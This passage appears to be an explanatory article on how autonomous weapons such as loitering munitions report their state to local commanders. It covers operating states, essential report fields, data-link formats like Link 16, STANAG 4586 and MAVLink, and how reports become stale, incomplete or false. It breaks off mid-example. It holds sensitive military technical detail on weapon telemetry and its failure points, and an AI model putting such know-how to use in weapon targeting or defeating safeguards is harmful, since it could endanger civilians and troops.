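# How autonomous weapons report their state to local commanders, and how those reports fail

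## What is an autonomous weapon's state, and who needs to know it?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, the person who runs the weapon or its control station. Some sit on a ship's deck and shoot at incoming missiles. Others fly over enemy territory for hours and dive on targets they find. After launch, a flying weapon moves, uses up its fuel or battery, switches between operating modes and may select a target. People on the ground learn about most of these changes only through status reports, messages the weapon sends over a radio, satellite or other data link.

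Local commanders use those messages in the most varied ways. A local commander is the officer directly responsible for the weapon's use in an area, such as a company commander or a ship's captain. This officer may have to call the weapon back, send it somewhere else or warn troops who are about to walk underneath it, usually without seeing the weapon or sitting at its controls. If a report is late, incomplete or wrong, the commander can make the wrong decision even when the weapon works as designed.

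### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that countries have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which most writers cite as Directive 3000.09. It is due for revision under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set a 90-day deadline. The 2023 text classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in targeting, and much less by the machine's sophistication.

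Israel's Harpy, a long-standing example of an autonomous weapon, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles while it looks for a target. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), the Harpy flies to an area its users set in advance, switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions, and attacks a radar it finds there. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY NG* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous", and IAI also advertises that a force can launch it without knowing where the target is. At launch, then, neither the operator nor the commander can say which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit one.

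An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. That control is useful only if the operator can tell what the weapon is doing. Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on warships, is the standard example. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, it detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that militaries run defensive systems of this kind under human supervision and intend them to fire on their own only when a person would be too slow.

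A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, fits this definition. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* describes an arming sequence in which a person must confirm the target. Earlier versions could keep chasing a target the operator had selected even after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

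A weapon's type can depend on how it is operated as well as how it is built. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They could plausibly count as autonomous, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen list three Israeli loitering munitions (the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K) that have both a fully autonomous mode and a mode with a person in control. A commander needs to know which mode such a weapon is in to know which type of weapon is overhead.

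Outsiders also have difficulty establishing a weapon's state after it has been used. A 2021 United Nations report described an attack on retreating forces in Libya with the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, which had no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, which the manufacturer disputes. They disagree about how the drone was used, and nobody can determine that by examining the hardware.

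### Operating states and the moves between them

A Department of Defense directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A variable is a single value, such as "search", and a vector is an ordered list of values, such as mode, position, altitude and remaining battery. Two munitions can both be in "search" while one has forty minutes of battery left and the other has four, so the mode alone describes very little of their status. The directive pairs this term with "state transition matrix", a table of the states a system can move into from each of its other states.

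A hypothetical loitering munition illustrates both ideas. It flies at 30 metres per second and sends a status report every 5 seconds, so it travels 150 metres between reports and sends 600 reports in a 50-minute flight. The speed and flight time are realistic. AeroVironment's data sheet *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2026) lists a loitering speed of 113 kilometres per hour, or about 31 metres per second, and an endurance of more than 50 minutes. The five-second interval is a round number chosen for convenience.

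Suppose it has five operating states. In "safe" it sits in its launcher with the warhead unarmed. In "transit" it flies to its assigned area, in "search" it circles and looks for a target, in "engage" it dives on one, and in "return" it flies home to land. (Many real munitions have no "return". Most of the models that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed destroy themselves if they find nothing to attack.) The designers allow these moves:

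| From | To safe | To transit | To search | To engage | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | yes | no | no | no |
| Transit | no | – | yes | no | yes |
| Search | no | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Engage | no | no | yes | – | no |
| Return | yes | no | no | no | – |

From "search", the munition can leave for a new area, start an attack or return home. From "engage", it either hits something or goes back to "search" when an operator calls off the dive. Recalling it during an attack therefore takes two changes of state, and between them the munition is still searching for targets.

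A commander can use the table to work out what may have happened since the last report. If that report was "search", an attack is one move away and may already have begun, so even a correct report rules out very little a few seconds later. If it was "transit", an attack is two moves away. If it was "return", the munition would have to land and be launched again before it could attack, so a correct report rules out an attack for the whole flight home. All of this assumes that the software follows the table, which is one reason why the department may require new testing after a change to the matrix.

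The table also shows only which moves are possible, not who can trigger them, so the same table fits semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous versions of the munition. In a semi-autonomous version, the munition moves from "search" to "engage" only against a target the operator has selected. In a supervised version, the software makes that move, but the operator can force the munition back to "search". In an autonomous version, the software makes the move alone.

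### From the weapon to headquarters

In the simplest arrangement, the weapon reports its status to the operator's control station, the operator passes the important part to the local commander, and the commander sends a still shorter version to higher headquarters. Real units involve more people. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike, in which it takes three to six people for one small drone to hit one target. A pilot flies the drone, another person watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to engage. Above this team, software such as Ukraine's Delta system helps keep drones out of each other's way and gives many units a common picture.

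The operator of one weapon, or a few, must decide whether it is flying properly, whether the object in the camera is the right one, and whether the attack should go on. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that when a loitering munition has a person in control, that person can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact and can order the munition to destroy itself, resume circling or, with some models, return to base. Higher headquarters makes decisions over much longer periods. It divides weapons among units, draws the boundaries between them and sets the rules for using force. It needs to know how many weapons are left and whether anything has gone badly wrong, but has little use for a position every five seconds.

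The local commander sits between the two and, unlike either of them, has to deal with everything else in the area. For example, a platoon may be about to enter a village near the edge of the search area. Someone may well have checked for friendly troops before launch, which Boulanin and Verbruggen describe as the operator's task for certain missiles that search an area for targets. But that check only covers the area as it was at launch, and a Harpy NG can circle for nine hours. The commander needs to know where the munition is now, whether it can still attack, and how soon it could reach the platoon. The example munition would take 100 seconds from 3 kilometres away.

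The operator and the commander also need different information about a recall. The operator sends the command and watches for the munition to turn. The commander may have promised an ambulance crew, or the other side in a local ceasefire, that it has turned, and so needs confirmation that it did, not just that the command was sent. Similarly, an operator can do the job without knowing that a medical helicopter's crew wants to cross the munition's airspace, but the commander has to know that the munition has left or crashed before letting the helicopter through, because a munition that has merely stopped reporting may still be there.

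A commander also needs to know the weapon's state to decide whether to strike a target again. If the reports stop just as the munition dives, it may have hit the target, missed it, or lost its radio on the way down. The operator has a blank screen, and there may well be nothing left to control. The commander must either fire another munition, possibly at a wreck, or hold fire and risk leaving a live target in front of the troops.

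Sometimes the target changes after a commander approves an attack. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm should have authority to hunt for them one by one, or how far the commander who approved the original attack would answer for an unlawful result. The commander would want to know about the scattering before the hunt began, but every drone could correctly report its own position, battery and mode without revealing that the tanks had moved.

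In its directive, the Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend as targets, so the commander's intentions count as well as the operator's. The department's requirement for clear feedback on system status, however, concerns the operator's display. Information about the system's status usually reaches the commander through at least one more person or piece of software.

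### Old, incomplete and false reports

A status report can mislead a commander because it is old, incomplete, or false. These problems can look identical on a screen, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

An old report was true when the weapon sent it but may not be true now. Suppose the example munition reports "search" and begins its dive one second later. For the next four seconds, everyone who relies on that report believes the munition is still circling. If the link is weak or jammed, that mistake can last for minutes.

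A report can be true and up to date but still incomplete. If the munition sends its position and battery level but not its mode, the commander sees a dot moving over the village and cannot tell whether the munition is searching for a target or returning. People can also leave out information. An operator whose display reads "recall sent, no acknowledgement" may tell the commander over the radio only that the munition is coming back.

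A false report contains a value that was wrong from the start. An enemy can broadcast counterfeit satellite-navigation signals, known as spoofing, and cause the munition to calculate a position two kilometres from its real one. The munition then transmits that position on schedule, with a correct timestamp. A faulty sensor or a coding error can also produce a false report. The Department of Defense lists all of these among the causes of failure, along with degraded communications and faulty interaction between people and machines. It counts a "perceived" loss of function as a failure, as well as an actual one.

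Sending reports more often gives the commander more recent information, but it doesn't correct a false position. Adding fields fills gaps but makes messages longer, on a link that may already be performing poorly. To catch a false value, the commander generally needs another source to compare it with, such as a ground radar or a soldier who can see the munition. A single report can be a minute old, omit the mode and give the wrong position all at once.

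Most of the accidents that outsiders can study in detail involve older automated systems and uncrewed vehicles, because so little is public about the newest weapons. Senior US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Just Security's account of Russia's V2U attack drone relies on Ukrainian intelligence and on reports that the drone can find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". If specialists cannot settle what the weapon does, a public record of what its status reports contained during a failure is unlikely.

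The older cases are still good evidence about data links that drop out, displays that hide the mode, and officers with seconds to decide, because these problems are much the same whether the machine dates from 1988 or 2026. They are weaker evidence about the software that picks the targets, since that part has changed most.

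## What must the weapon report?

A local commander with an autonomous weapon overhead can leave it alone, redirect it, recall it, warn other people about it, or count it as spent. The status report should include any value that could change which of these the commander chooses. It therefore needs more than position and battery level, but it can omit much of what engineers collect. Motor temperature, for example, matters to the commander only when it threatens to bring the weapon down.

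### What each decision requires

To leave the weapon alone, the commander needs to know that it is inside its assigned area, what mode it is in, what it may attack without approval, and whether it has selected a target and on what basis. The commander also needs to know whether the sensor that recognises targets still works. This is easy to forget because a munition with mud on its lens still flies normally. If the report omits the sensor's condition, nobody has a reason to intervene when a munition searching for tanks can't distinguish them from tractors.

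To redirect a weapon, a commander needs to know its position, its remaining energy, the condition of its navigation equipment and its current order. Without the energy figure, the commander may send a munition to an area it cannot reach, and it will come down on the way with its warhead aboard. The weapon must also be capable of the new task. In Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting drones and sensors and giving them tasks, each machine has a catalogue of the tasks it can perform, and Anduril says the software sends it only tasks in that catalogue.

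To recall a weapon, a commander needs to know whether it accepted the order, whether it has enough energy to return, and what state its warhead is in. If the report leaves out the warhead's state, the launch crew could walk up to a munition that is still armed after landing.

To warn troops or an ambulance crew, a commander needs to know where the weapon is, how inaccurate that position might be, which way the weapon is heading, what it is permitted to attack and how long it can stay airborne. If the report gives a position without its likely error, the commander may warn the platoon on the east side of a village while the weapon circles over the west side. If the report omits what the weapon is permitted to attack, the commander has to warn everybody, which interrupts the work of people who were never at risk.

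To count the weapon as spent, the commander needs its last mode and position, any sign that the warhead went off, and the latest time it could still be flying. Without that time, the commander cannot tell how long to treat a silent munition as if it were still in flight. "Spent" can mean that a munition cannot attack again or that it is no longer dangerous. One with a flat battery cannot attack again, but it may be lying in a field with live explosive in it.

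### The facts one by one

The example munition from the previous section flies at 30 metres per second for 50 minutes and reports every 5 seconds. Suppose it took off at 14:00 and the time is now 14:38.

The weapon must report an estimate of error with its position, because the dot on the commander's map looks the same whether the error is small or large. Satellite navigation might be accurate to 10 metres, for example. When jamming blocks it, the software works out the position from speed and heading, which might add an error of 2 per cent of the distance flown since the jamming began. (Real figures vary a lot with the equipment.) After 100 seconds of jamming, a munition that has flown 3 kilometres could be about 70 metres from its reported position. After ten minutes at the same speed, the error could be about 370 metres.

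The report should convert battery charge into the time remaining in the air and the time remaining for a recall. At 14:38 the munition has 24 per cent of its charge left, enough for 12 minutes. If it is 9 kilometres from its launcher, the flight home takes five minutes in still air, so a recall will work for another seven. A headwind of 10 metres per second slows it to 20 metres per second over the ground, so the flight takes seven and a half minutes and a recall will work for only four and a half. The percentage itself may be partly guesswork. MAVLink's *Dialect*, documentation for an open message format that many small drones use, allows software to calculate the charge from the battery's design capacity when its present capacity is not known, and an old battery can hold much less than it was designed for.

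A weapon should report what it can still do as well as what has broken, because faults that affect flight call for different decisions from faults that affect targeting. A munition with a failing camera and a sound motor should come home, but one with a failing motor may not be able to. MAVLink's *Dialect* documentation defines a "critical" state, in which a drone has left normal flight but can still navigate, and an "emergency" state, in which it has lost control of some or all of its airframe and is going down. The commander can try to recall a drone in the critical state, but should warn anyone beneath one in the emergency state.

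People easily confuse mode, permission state and arming. The mode is what the weapon is doing, the permission state is the set of actions its software may take at that moment without new human input, and arming is whether the warhead can go off. A munition in "search" might have permission to attack any armoured vehicle in its area, or only to send back pictures, and a commander who sees only the mode can't tell which. Permissions may also change when the link fails, so the weapon must report the current set, which may differ from the one the commander approved at launch. The word "armed" can also mislead, because in drone software it usually means that the motors can turn. A display borrowed from a civil drone could therefore show "disarmed" for a munition sitting on the ground with a live warhead.

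If the weapon has selected a target, the report should identify the target and state whether a person or the software chose it, which sensor was used, and what the object matched. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that users should have to understand what will trigger a weapon's use of force. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, told the same committee that munitions that home on radar rely on the assumption that the radar belongs to an air-defence site, but it could be on a hospital roof. If the report reads "Target: radar signal at this grid reference, no image" instead of just "Target: radar", the commander has something to question, and somebody can at least look up the building.

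The report should also give the number of the last order the weapon accepted. Each task in Anduril's Lattice has a version and a record of who created it and who last updated it, which is useful when the operator and another headquarters can both change the weapon's task. MAVLink's draft messages include a checksum of the flight plan, a short number computed from the plan's contents. If the munition's checksum differs from the control station's, the munition is flying a different plan from the one at the station.

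Finally, the weapon must report when it measured each value. A message sent at 14:38 can combine a position taken that second with a camera check from before launch. Paddy Walker, a former British cavalry officer who researches autonomous weapons, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that frequent sensor readings take a great deal of processing, while infrequent ones leave the weapon with obsolete data. Designers will presumably read some sensors less often than others, and a single timestamp for the whole message would hide that. *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), a review for the Australian defence department, recommended a common time base, so that people can work out afterwards what caused what, and "black box" recording of the system's decisions.

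### Ordered mode and actual mode

The ordered mode is the one the last accepted order calls for, and the actual mode is what the weapon is doing. They often differ for a few seconds while a munition turns. If they differ for a minute, something is probably wrong.

*Current and Future Challenges in Augmenting Situational Awareness for Remote Autonomous Systems* (Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues) describes command and control in terms of the actual state of the battlefield, the commander's intent and the outcome. A commander who cannot see the munition can easily think the word "return" on a screen means that the munition is returning, when it only records the order to return.

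Anduril's *Update tasks* describes how a task in Lattice passes from "sent" to "machine receipt" to "acknowledged". The machine reports the second and third statuses and increases a status number with each report, so software can tell a new report from an old one. None of the three statuses confirms that a drone ordered home has turned back.

Suppose order 6 told the munition to search and order 7 recalls it. Its reports could then look like this:

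| What happened to the recall | Last order accepted | Ordered mode | Actual mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | 6 | search | search |
| The munition accepted it but has not turned | 7 | return | search |
| The munition accepted it and turned | 7 | return | return |

In the first row, the ordered and actual modes match because the munition can report only the orders it has received. A display that compares the two modes would show no problem, even though the commander believes the munition is returning. The commander can detect the problem from the order number. A munition that received the recall but refused it, perhaps because its battery was too low, would produce the same row, so a refusal needs its own message with a reason.

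### "No fault", "not checked" and "unknown"

"No fault" should mean that the software ran a check and found nothing wrong. "Not checked" means that it ran no check, perhaps because the sensor is off or because the test works only on the ground. "Unknown" means that the check produced no result, or that the result never reached the display.

For each sensor it lists, MAVLink has separate flags for whether the sensor is present, enabled and healthy, so a display can show that a sensor is fitted but switched off. But the health flag has only two values, 0 for an error and 1 for healthy, so it cannot show that a sensor's health is unknown.

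The format reserves special numbers for battery readings that the drone's autopilot did not send. It uses 65,535 millivolts for a missing voltage and –1, in units of 0.01 amps, for a missing current. A display that ignores this convention will show 65.5 volts and –0.01 amps. The voltage error is safer because somebody might notice that the number is absurd, while –0.01 amps looks like a battery at rest.

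One MAVLink flag reports the result of the checks a drone runs before its motors can start. Its description includes the words "Always healthy when armed", so the flag is useful to an operator only while the drone is on the ground.

Civil data-centre software often handles missing answers better. VMware's *NSX-T Data Center REST API* lists components of one product as healthy, degraded, failed or unknown, and changes the status to unknown if the connection drops. Elastic's *Get the status of the Entity Store* uses green, yellow and red, plus separate values for "unavailable" and "unknown".

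Combining many checks into one light loses these distinctions again. In *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, a 2026 package of interface definitions for Lattice, a machine's overall health is "typically a roll-up" of the health of its components, though the package keeps the state of the connection separate. The result depends on the rule for the roll-up. Suppose the light is green unless a component reports a fault. Munition A has passed all eight of its checks in the last five seconds. Munition B has passed only five. Its camera check dates from before launch, its satellite receiver is off, and its warhead sensor is not responding. Neither has reported a fault, so both show green. If B has also accepted a recall but is still circling, its light stays green, because the light covers only the health of components and not the munition's mode.

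A status light makes sense because twelve munitions with eight components each would give a commander 96 values to read every five seconds, which nobody will do. The light would be more useful if it were tied to a particular decision. Green for "can come home" would require that the motor, navigation equipment and battery had all recently passed their checks, and green for "can keep searching" would also require a recent pass from the camera. If any required component was unchecked or its state unknown, the light would not be green. This would produce many more amber lights, and people tend to ignore a light that is always amber, so designers would have to be strict about which checks count.

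### What existing systems check

In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found 42 military systems that could manage some part of their own functioning, either by recharging or refueling themselves or by detecting and diagnosing faults. The count may be too low, because news articles and sales brochures seldom mention such functions. All 42 were under remote control or human supervision. Self-repair was still experimental, and fault detection was basic. The SW-4, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, could detect engine failure, loss of its data link and vortex ring state, in which a helicopter sinks into its own downwash and loses lift.

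Two years earlier Pilling had urged Australia to set defence-wide standards for machines that monitor their own health, starting with the simpler automated ones. He used the term "autonomic system" for a machine that can measure its own capacity, health and performance, then report the result or, preferably, reconfigure itself.

The lists are longer now. MAVLink has status flags for the battery, propulsion, terrain data, collision avoidance, satellite communications, data logging, the geofence (a boundary set in software) and a parachute or other recovery system, among others. *lattice-sdk 0.1.2* allows each component to report its health separately. But MAVLink was not designed for weapons, and its flags are mostly about flying and communicating. Target recognition is harder to check in this way, because the software can label a tractor as a tank even when the camera's picture is sharp and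 no component has failed.

### Software versions and learning

Two munitions that were identical when they left the factory may later differ. Walker gave the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee the example of two machines that set off on a Tuesday, one behind a hill and the other to the commander's right flank. By Wednesday both have learned from experience and one has received a software update, but the commander doesn't know whether the machine behind the hill received it too.

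The update is the easier half of this problem, since the report can include a software version. That field will matter more if armies follow the recommendation in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability*, an Australian Army Research Centre article, that military robots allow rapid changes to their control logic between deployments.

Learning is harder to report. In his doctoral thesis, *War Without Oversight*, Walker (2019) lists "anchoring" among the technical obstacles to autonomous weapons. Anchoring is the question of how far new sensor data should change the software's initial picture of the world. He gave the Lords the example of a machine that swerves 30 degrees to avoid a pothole, and asked whether it should always swerve 30 degrees from then on. Two munitions could both correctly report version 2.3 and still behave differently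 because they had learned different responses to such events.

This worry was more about future weapons than existing ones. Sharkey told the same committee that training would not happen on the battlefield, because it can take millions of repetitions. Moyes wanted to prohibit weapons that keep learning their target profiles after activation, but he was not sure that any existing weapon was clearly beyond meaningful human control. If designers freeze the software at launch, reporting its version number is enough to identify it.

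Walker also suggested that commanders should have a positive duty to know what is happening "at the target end". A status report can meet only part of that duty, as in the earlier example of the tanks that scattered. His 2025 book, which has the same title as the thesis, calls for the capacity to intervene in time and for human control before, during and after the use of force. Hamilton and Wood, in *Book Review*, object that the book does not explain how to put these principles into practice. They also dispute his claim that such weapons hand the decision to kill to a computer. They write that practitioners see the machine as carrying out the commander's decision to deploy it. A commander who takes this view has, if anything, more need of a good report, because knowing whether the machine is still carrying out that decision requires knowing what it is doing.

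### The munition's report, in full and in five fields

At 14:38 the example munition, with satellite navigation jammed for the last 100 seconds, might send this:

| Field | Value | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and software | Munition 4, version 2.3 | 14:00:00 |
| Position | 9.0 km east of launcher, error up to 70 m | 14:38:00 |
| Movement | North at 30 m/s, height 150 m | 14:38:00 |
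| Battery | 24% | 14:37:58 |
| Time remaining | 12 min in the air, 7 min for a recall | 14:37:58 |
| Flight faults | Motor and controls: no fault. Satellite navigation: fault | 14:37:55 |
| Camera | Not checked since launch | 13:58:00 |
| Ordered mode | Return | 14:37:40 |
| Actual mode | Search | 14:38:00 |
| Permission state | May attack armoured vehicles in Area B until 14:45 | 14:38:00 |
| Warhead | Armed | 14:37:59 |
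| Target | One vehicle, tracked but not under attack; software chose it from camera image | 14:37:57 |
| Last order accepted | Order 7 (return), from operator | 14:37:40 |

Although no single line here is very alarming, together they describe a munition that accepted a recall 20 seconds ago and is still searching. Its warhead is armed, it has permission to attack, and it picked its target with a camera last checked before launch. The commander should warn the platoon immediately if it has vehicles in Area B.

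When the link is poor, the five fields to keep are the time of measurement, the position with its error, the actual mode, the permission state and the last order accepted. Because the message carries only one time, the software has to read the other four values at the same moment. In an area 20 kilometres square, a position to the nearest 10 metres needs 22 bits. The time of day in seconds needs 17 bits, the size of the position error 3 and the mode 3. The permission state needs 4 bits if up to 15 states are agreed before launch, and an order number up to 63 needs 6. The total is 55 bits, which fits in seven bytes before addressing, error checking and encryption are added. The codes for error, mode and permission each leave room for "unknown".

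Several of the missing fields are unnecessary. The operator can look up order 7 to see that the ordered mode was a return. Everyone can treat the warhead as armed until a report shows otherwise. The control station can use the launch time to estimate the time remaining, and would expect the munition to be on the ground by about 14:50. If the battery is draining faster than expected, the munition will come down sooner. Troops would then be warned for longer than necessary, which is safe, but a late recall may leave the munition too little charge to return, so the commander should order a recall early.

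Losing reports of faults and the camera's condition does more harm. The munition could send these reports only when something changes, but on a poor link a message reporting a fault may be lost. The display should therefore mark every missing field as "unknown" rather than leave the last green value on the screen.

The target is the hardest field to leave out. The operator of a semi-autonomous munition chose the target, so the control station already has it, but an autonomous munition holds that information only on board. A description good enough to act on would take up more room than the other five fields combined. The permission state partly makes up for the missing description because it limits the attack to armoured vehicles in Area B, provided that the software recognises them correctly. A commander who would not accept that limit without seeing the target should recall the munition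 based on the short report.

Which five fields the weapon should report also depends on the weapon. If a munition takes no orders after launch, reporting the last order it accepted is useless, so it should report the time remaining instead.

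## How does a report get from the weapon to the commander?

A measurement that munition 4 takes at 14:38:00 appears on the commander's screen at 14:38:05. The report takes 0.5 seconds to reach the control station and 2.5 seconds to pass through a gateway, which is equipment or software that translates messages from one network's format into another's. The command software and the display add 2 seconds. These delays are illustrative, and a real chain could be much faster or slower. The report can also change before anyone reads it.

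| Step | Finished at | What can happen to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 14:38:00.0 | Delayed: the newest battery reading is already two seconds old |
| Encoding | 14:38:00.1 | Rounded: a heading of 4 degrees becomes "north" |
| Transmission | 14:38:00.4 | Dropped: jamming destroys the message and the munition does not repeat it |
| Control station | 14:38:00.5 | Relabelled: the station's clock time replaces the time of measurement |
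| Gateway | 14:38:03.0 | Dropped: the next format has no field for the permission state |
| Command software | 14:38:04.0 | Merged: four munitions become one group |
| Display | 14:38:05.0 | Rounded: the symbol covers 500 metres of the map |

A commander can allow for delay if the report still includes the time of measurement when it arrives. Rounding is usually harmless if everyone knows how coarse it is, and a good display can mark a dropped field as "unknown". Relabelling is harder to catch because the report looks complete, but one of its values has changed meaning.

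### Weapon messages on Link 16

Link 16 is a radio network over which US and allied aircraft, ships and ground units exchange messages in fixed formats. Weapons were added to the network later. Koudelka wrote in *Network-enabled Precision Guided Munitions* (2005) that American guided bombs of the time gave no information to anyone beyond the platforms that launched them or marked their targets. He wanted them to report their position in flight, the time left before impact and, just before the warhead went off, an assessment of the hit.

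The US Air Force and Navy led a series of test flights to develop common messages for this purpose, under the name Weapon Data Link Network. Reusing existing messages would have been cheaper, but engineers wanted a standard that would also suit future weapons and sensors. Hansen's *Flight showcases future Weapon Data Link Network* reports that the team made more than 140 runs in 12 missions, and that the weapons reported their status and sent bomb-hit indications as planned. The team only simulated the weapon releases, however, so the flights are good evidence that the equipment could exchange the messages but weaker evidence that a bomb could send one in the last moments of a real dive.

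Finlayson's 2008 briefing, *Joint Surface Warfare Joint Capability Technology Demonstration*, describes the three messages that came out of this work. J11.1 carries orders to the weapon, J11.0 carries the weapon's responses and status, and J11.2 passes between the people and aircraft that control it. For example, if a fighter and a surveillance aircraft are attacking a ship, they first use J11.2 to agree who will control the weapon and who will update its target. After the fighter releases the weapon, the surveillance aircraft sends it the ship's new positions in J11.1 messages. The weapon replies in J11.0 with acknowledgements, its track in flight and finally a bomb-hit indication.

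J11.0 has ten uses, each with its own number. The weapon can use it to accept an order, refuse an order, answer a "ping" or check in with a new controller during a handover. It can send its in-flight track in a basic or a supplementary form, report a contact, check in after losing communications, announce that it has aborted its attack or send the bomb-hit indication. The abort message is especially useful to a local commander because, without it, an aborted attack can look just like a miss or a broken radio.

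The message begins with a status field for each of the fuze and payload, the mission processor, the inertial sensors, satellite navigation, terminal guidance, and the propulsion and controls. It also includes a base time, the navigation mode and a confidence value for the seeker's target acquisition. These fields give a commander much of the information needed for a recall or a warning. None of these opening fields gives the permission state, but that state mattered less for weapons that flew towards a target somebody had already chosen.

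A commander can easily read too much into a bomb-hit indication. The weapon has to transmit it before the explosion destroys the radio, so it can describe the weapon's last moments but not the damage. If the indication arrives, the commander has good reason to count the weapon as spent, but usually needs another camera or a person with a view of the target to tell whether the target was destroyed.

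Two aircraft with Link 16 radios can handle J11.0 messages differently. Finlayson shows the spreadsheet his team used to compare which fields each platform could transmit and receive in each software version. If the weapon transmits its seeker confidence but the aircraft's software does not process that field, the value is lost at the aircraft even though the radio link worked.

NATO later approved the messages as part of a 1,400-page change to Link 16. About 100 specialists had worked on the change over ten years, according to NAVAIR's *NAWCWD engineer leads weapon control to new level*. Before that, each weapon's data link was unique. Under the rules for the new messages, a controller can hand a weapon over to someone else, but nobody can take it from the current controller. This leaves a traceable chain of custody and prevents two controllers from giving a weapon conflicting commands.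 However, a local commander who sees a weapon heading for the wrong village cannot take it over without first reaching the current controller.

### Drone messages under STANAG 4586

NATO has a separate standard for drones, STANAG 4586, which covers the messages between an aircraft and its control station and from the station to command systems. The draft of its third edition sorts the aircraft messages into 27 groups, including flight status, subsystem status, weapons status, data-link status and autonomy. *Katalog chinnih standartiv NATO*, a catalogue from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists the fourth edition, dated 5 April 2017, as current, so some of these details may have changed.

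The draft standard sets a maximum delay for each message. The limit is 1 second for the message that carries the aircraft's position, 2 seconds for its operating mode and 10 seconds for its configuration. These limits cover only the delay inside the control station, between the data link connection and the operator's screen and controls. They leave out the radio, the gateway and everything after them, so a report could arrive a minute late even if every limit were met.

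Under NATO's draft standard, a drone's control station may receive only part of the drone's state, depending on the station's level. A level 3 station monitors or controls what the drone carries, such as a camera or a missile, while a level 4 station monitors or controls the aircraft. The draft requires position and weapons status at level 3, but the operating-mode report only from level 4 upwards. A level 3 station can therefore follow the standard and show where an armed drone is and the condition of its missiles without showing which mode the drone is flying in. This division makes sense for a large drone with separate crews for the aircraft and its sensors, but it suits a loitering munition badly because the aircraft is also the weapon.

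Every message begins with a row of bits that show which fields it contains, so designers can leave out optional fields to save space. The timestamp is one of these. The draft recommends including it, but without it, the receiver must assume that messages were sent in the order in which they arrived. Suppose the munition reports "search" over a slow relay and then "return" over a direct radio link. If "return" arrives first, a station without timestamps will treat "search" as the newer report and show that the munition has resumed searching.

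The draft also allows some reports to be lost. It sends them over UDP, a protocol that sends a message to many receivers at once and does not check whether it arrived. Important messages can require an acknowledgement, but routine state reports do not. This is sensible for position, because a new report is more useful than a second copy of an old one. It works less well for a report that the munition sends only once, such as one saying that it has selected a target. Designers should either require an acknowledgement for that report or repeat the information in later ones.

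Manufacturers may add "private" messages for features that the common set does not cover, which lets them report something new without waiting years for a committee. The U.S. Army (2026) still bases its drone control messages on STANAG 4586, and its newer set of profiles adds collaborative and autonomous behaviours and a more robust handover process. It publishes private message documents alongside the control messages, but only to recipients eligible for export-controlled technical material. If a munition's permission state is in a private message, a station without the right document will show the munition but not what it may attack.

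The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, use a government-owned software architecture called A-GRA. Its main purpose is to let the Air Force replace one company's autonomy software with another's without rebuilding the aircraft. It standardises how that software connects to the rest of the jet, but does not settle which parts of its state the jet reports to the fighter pilot, or which of those the pilot's aircraft passes on to an officer on the ground.

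### MAVLink's heartbeat

MAVLink, the open drone format, is built around a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals to show that the sender is still working and connected. A drone normally sends one every second. The heartbeat's nine bytes of content give the vehicle type, autopilot type, mode, general system status and protocol version. Position, battery and most other values travel in separate messages at their own rates, so a control station can have a heartbeat from this second and a position from ten seconds ago.

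The draft of STANAG 4586 also lists a heartbeat, a message that either side can request from the other. In both formats the heartbeat is useful and uses few resources, but it shows only that the radio and the software that produces the message are running, so it will continue even if the camera has failed.

The mode field in MAVLink's heartbeat also shows how relabelling happens. Part of the field is a number whose meaning depends on the autopilot. In ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, mode 11 sends a fixed-wing aircraft back to its launch point, but on a multirotor it selects "drift", a manual flying mode. Software that uses the wrong list of modes will translate a correctly received 11 into the wrong mode name. The heartbeat includes the vehicle type, so software can choose the right list unless a gateway has forwarded the mode without the type.

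### What the gateway takes out

The operator's control station and the commander's map rarely use the same format. Even NATO's draft specifies compact binary messages between the drone and the control station, but formatted text messages from the station to command systems. Somebody has to write rules for converting one format to the other, including what to do when a field has no equivalent.

Suppose the commander's network uses a format that its designers intended for unarmed reconnaissance drones. The gateway could do this to the 14:38 report:
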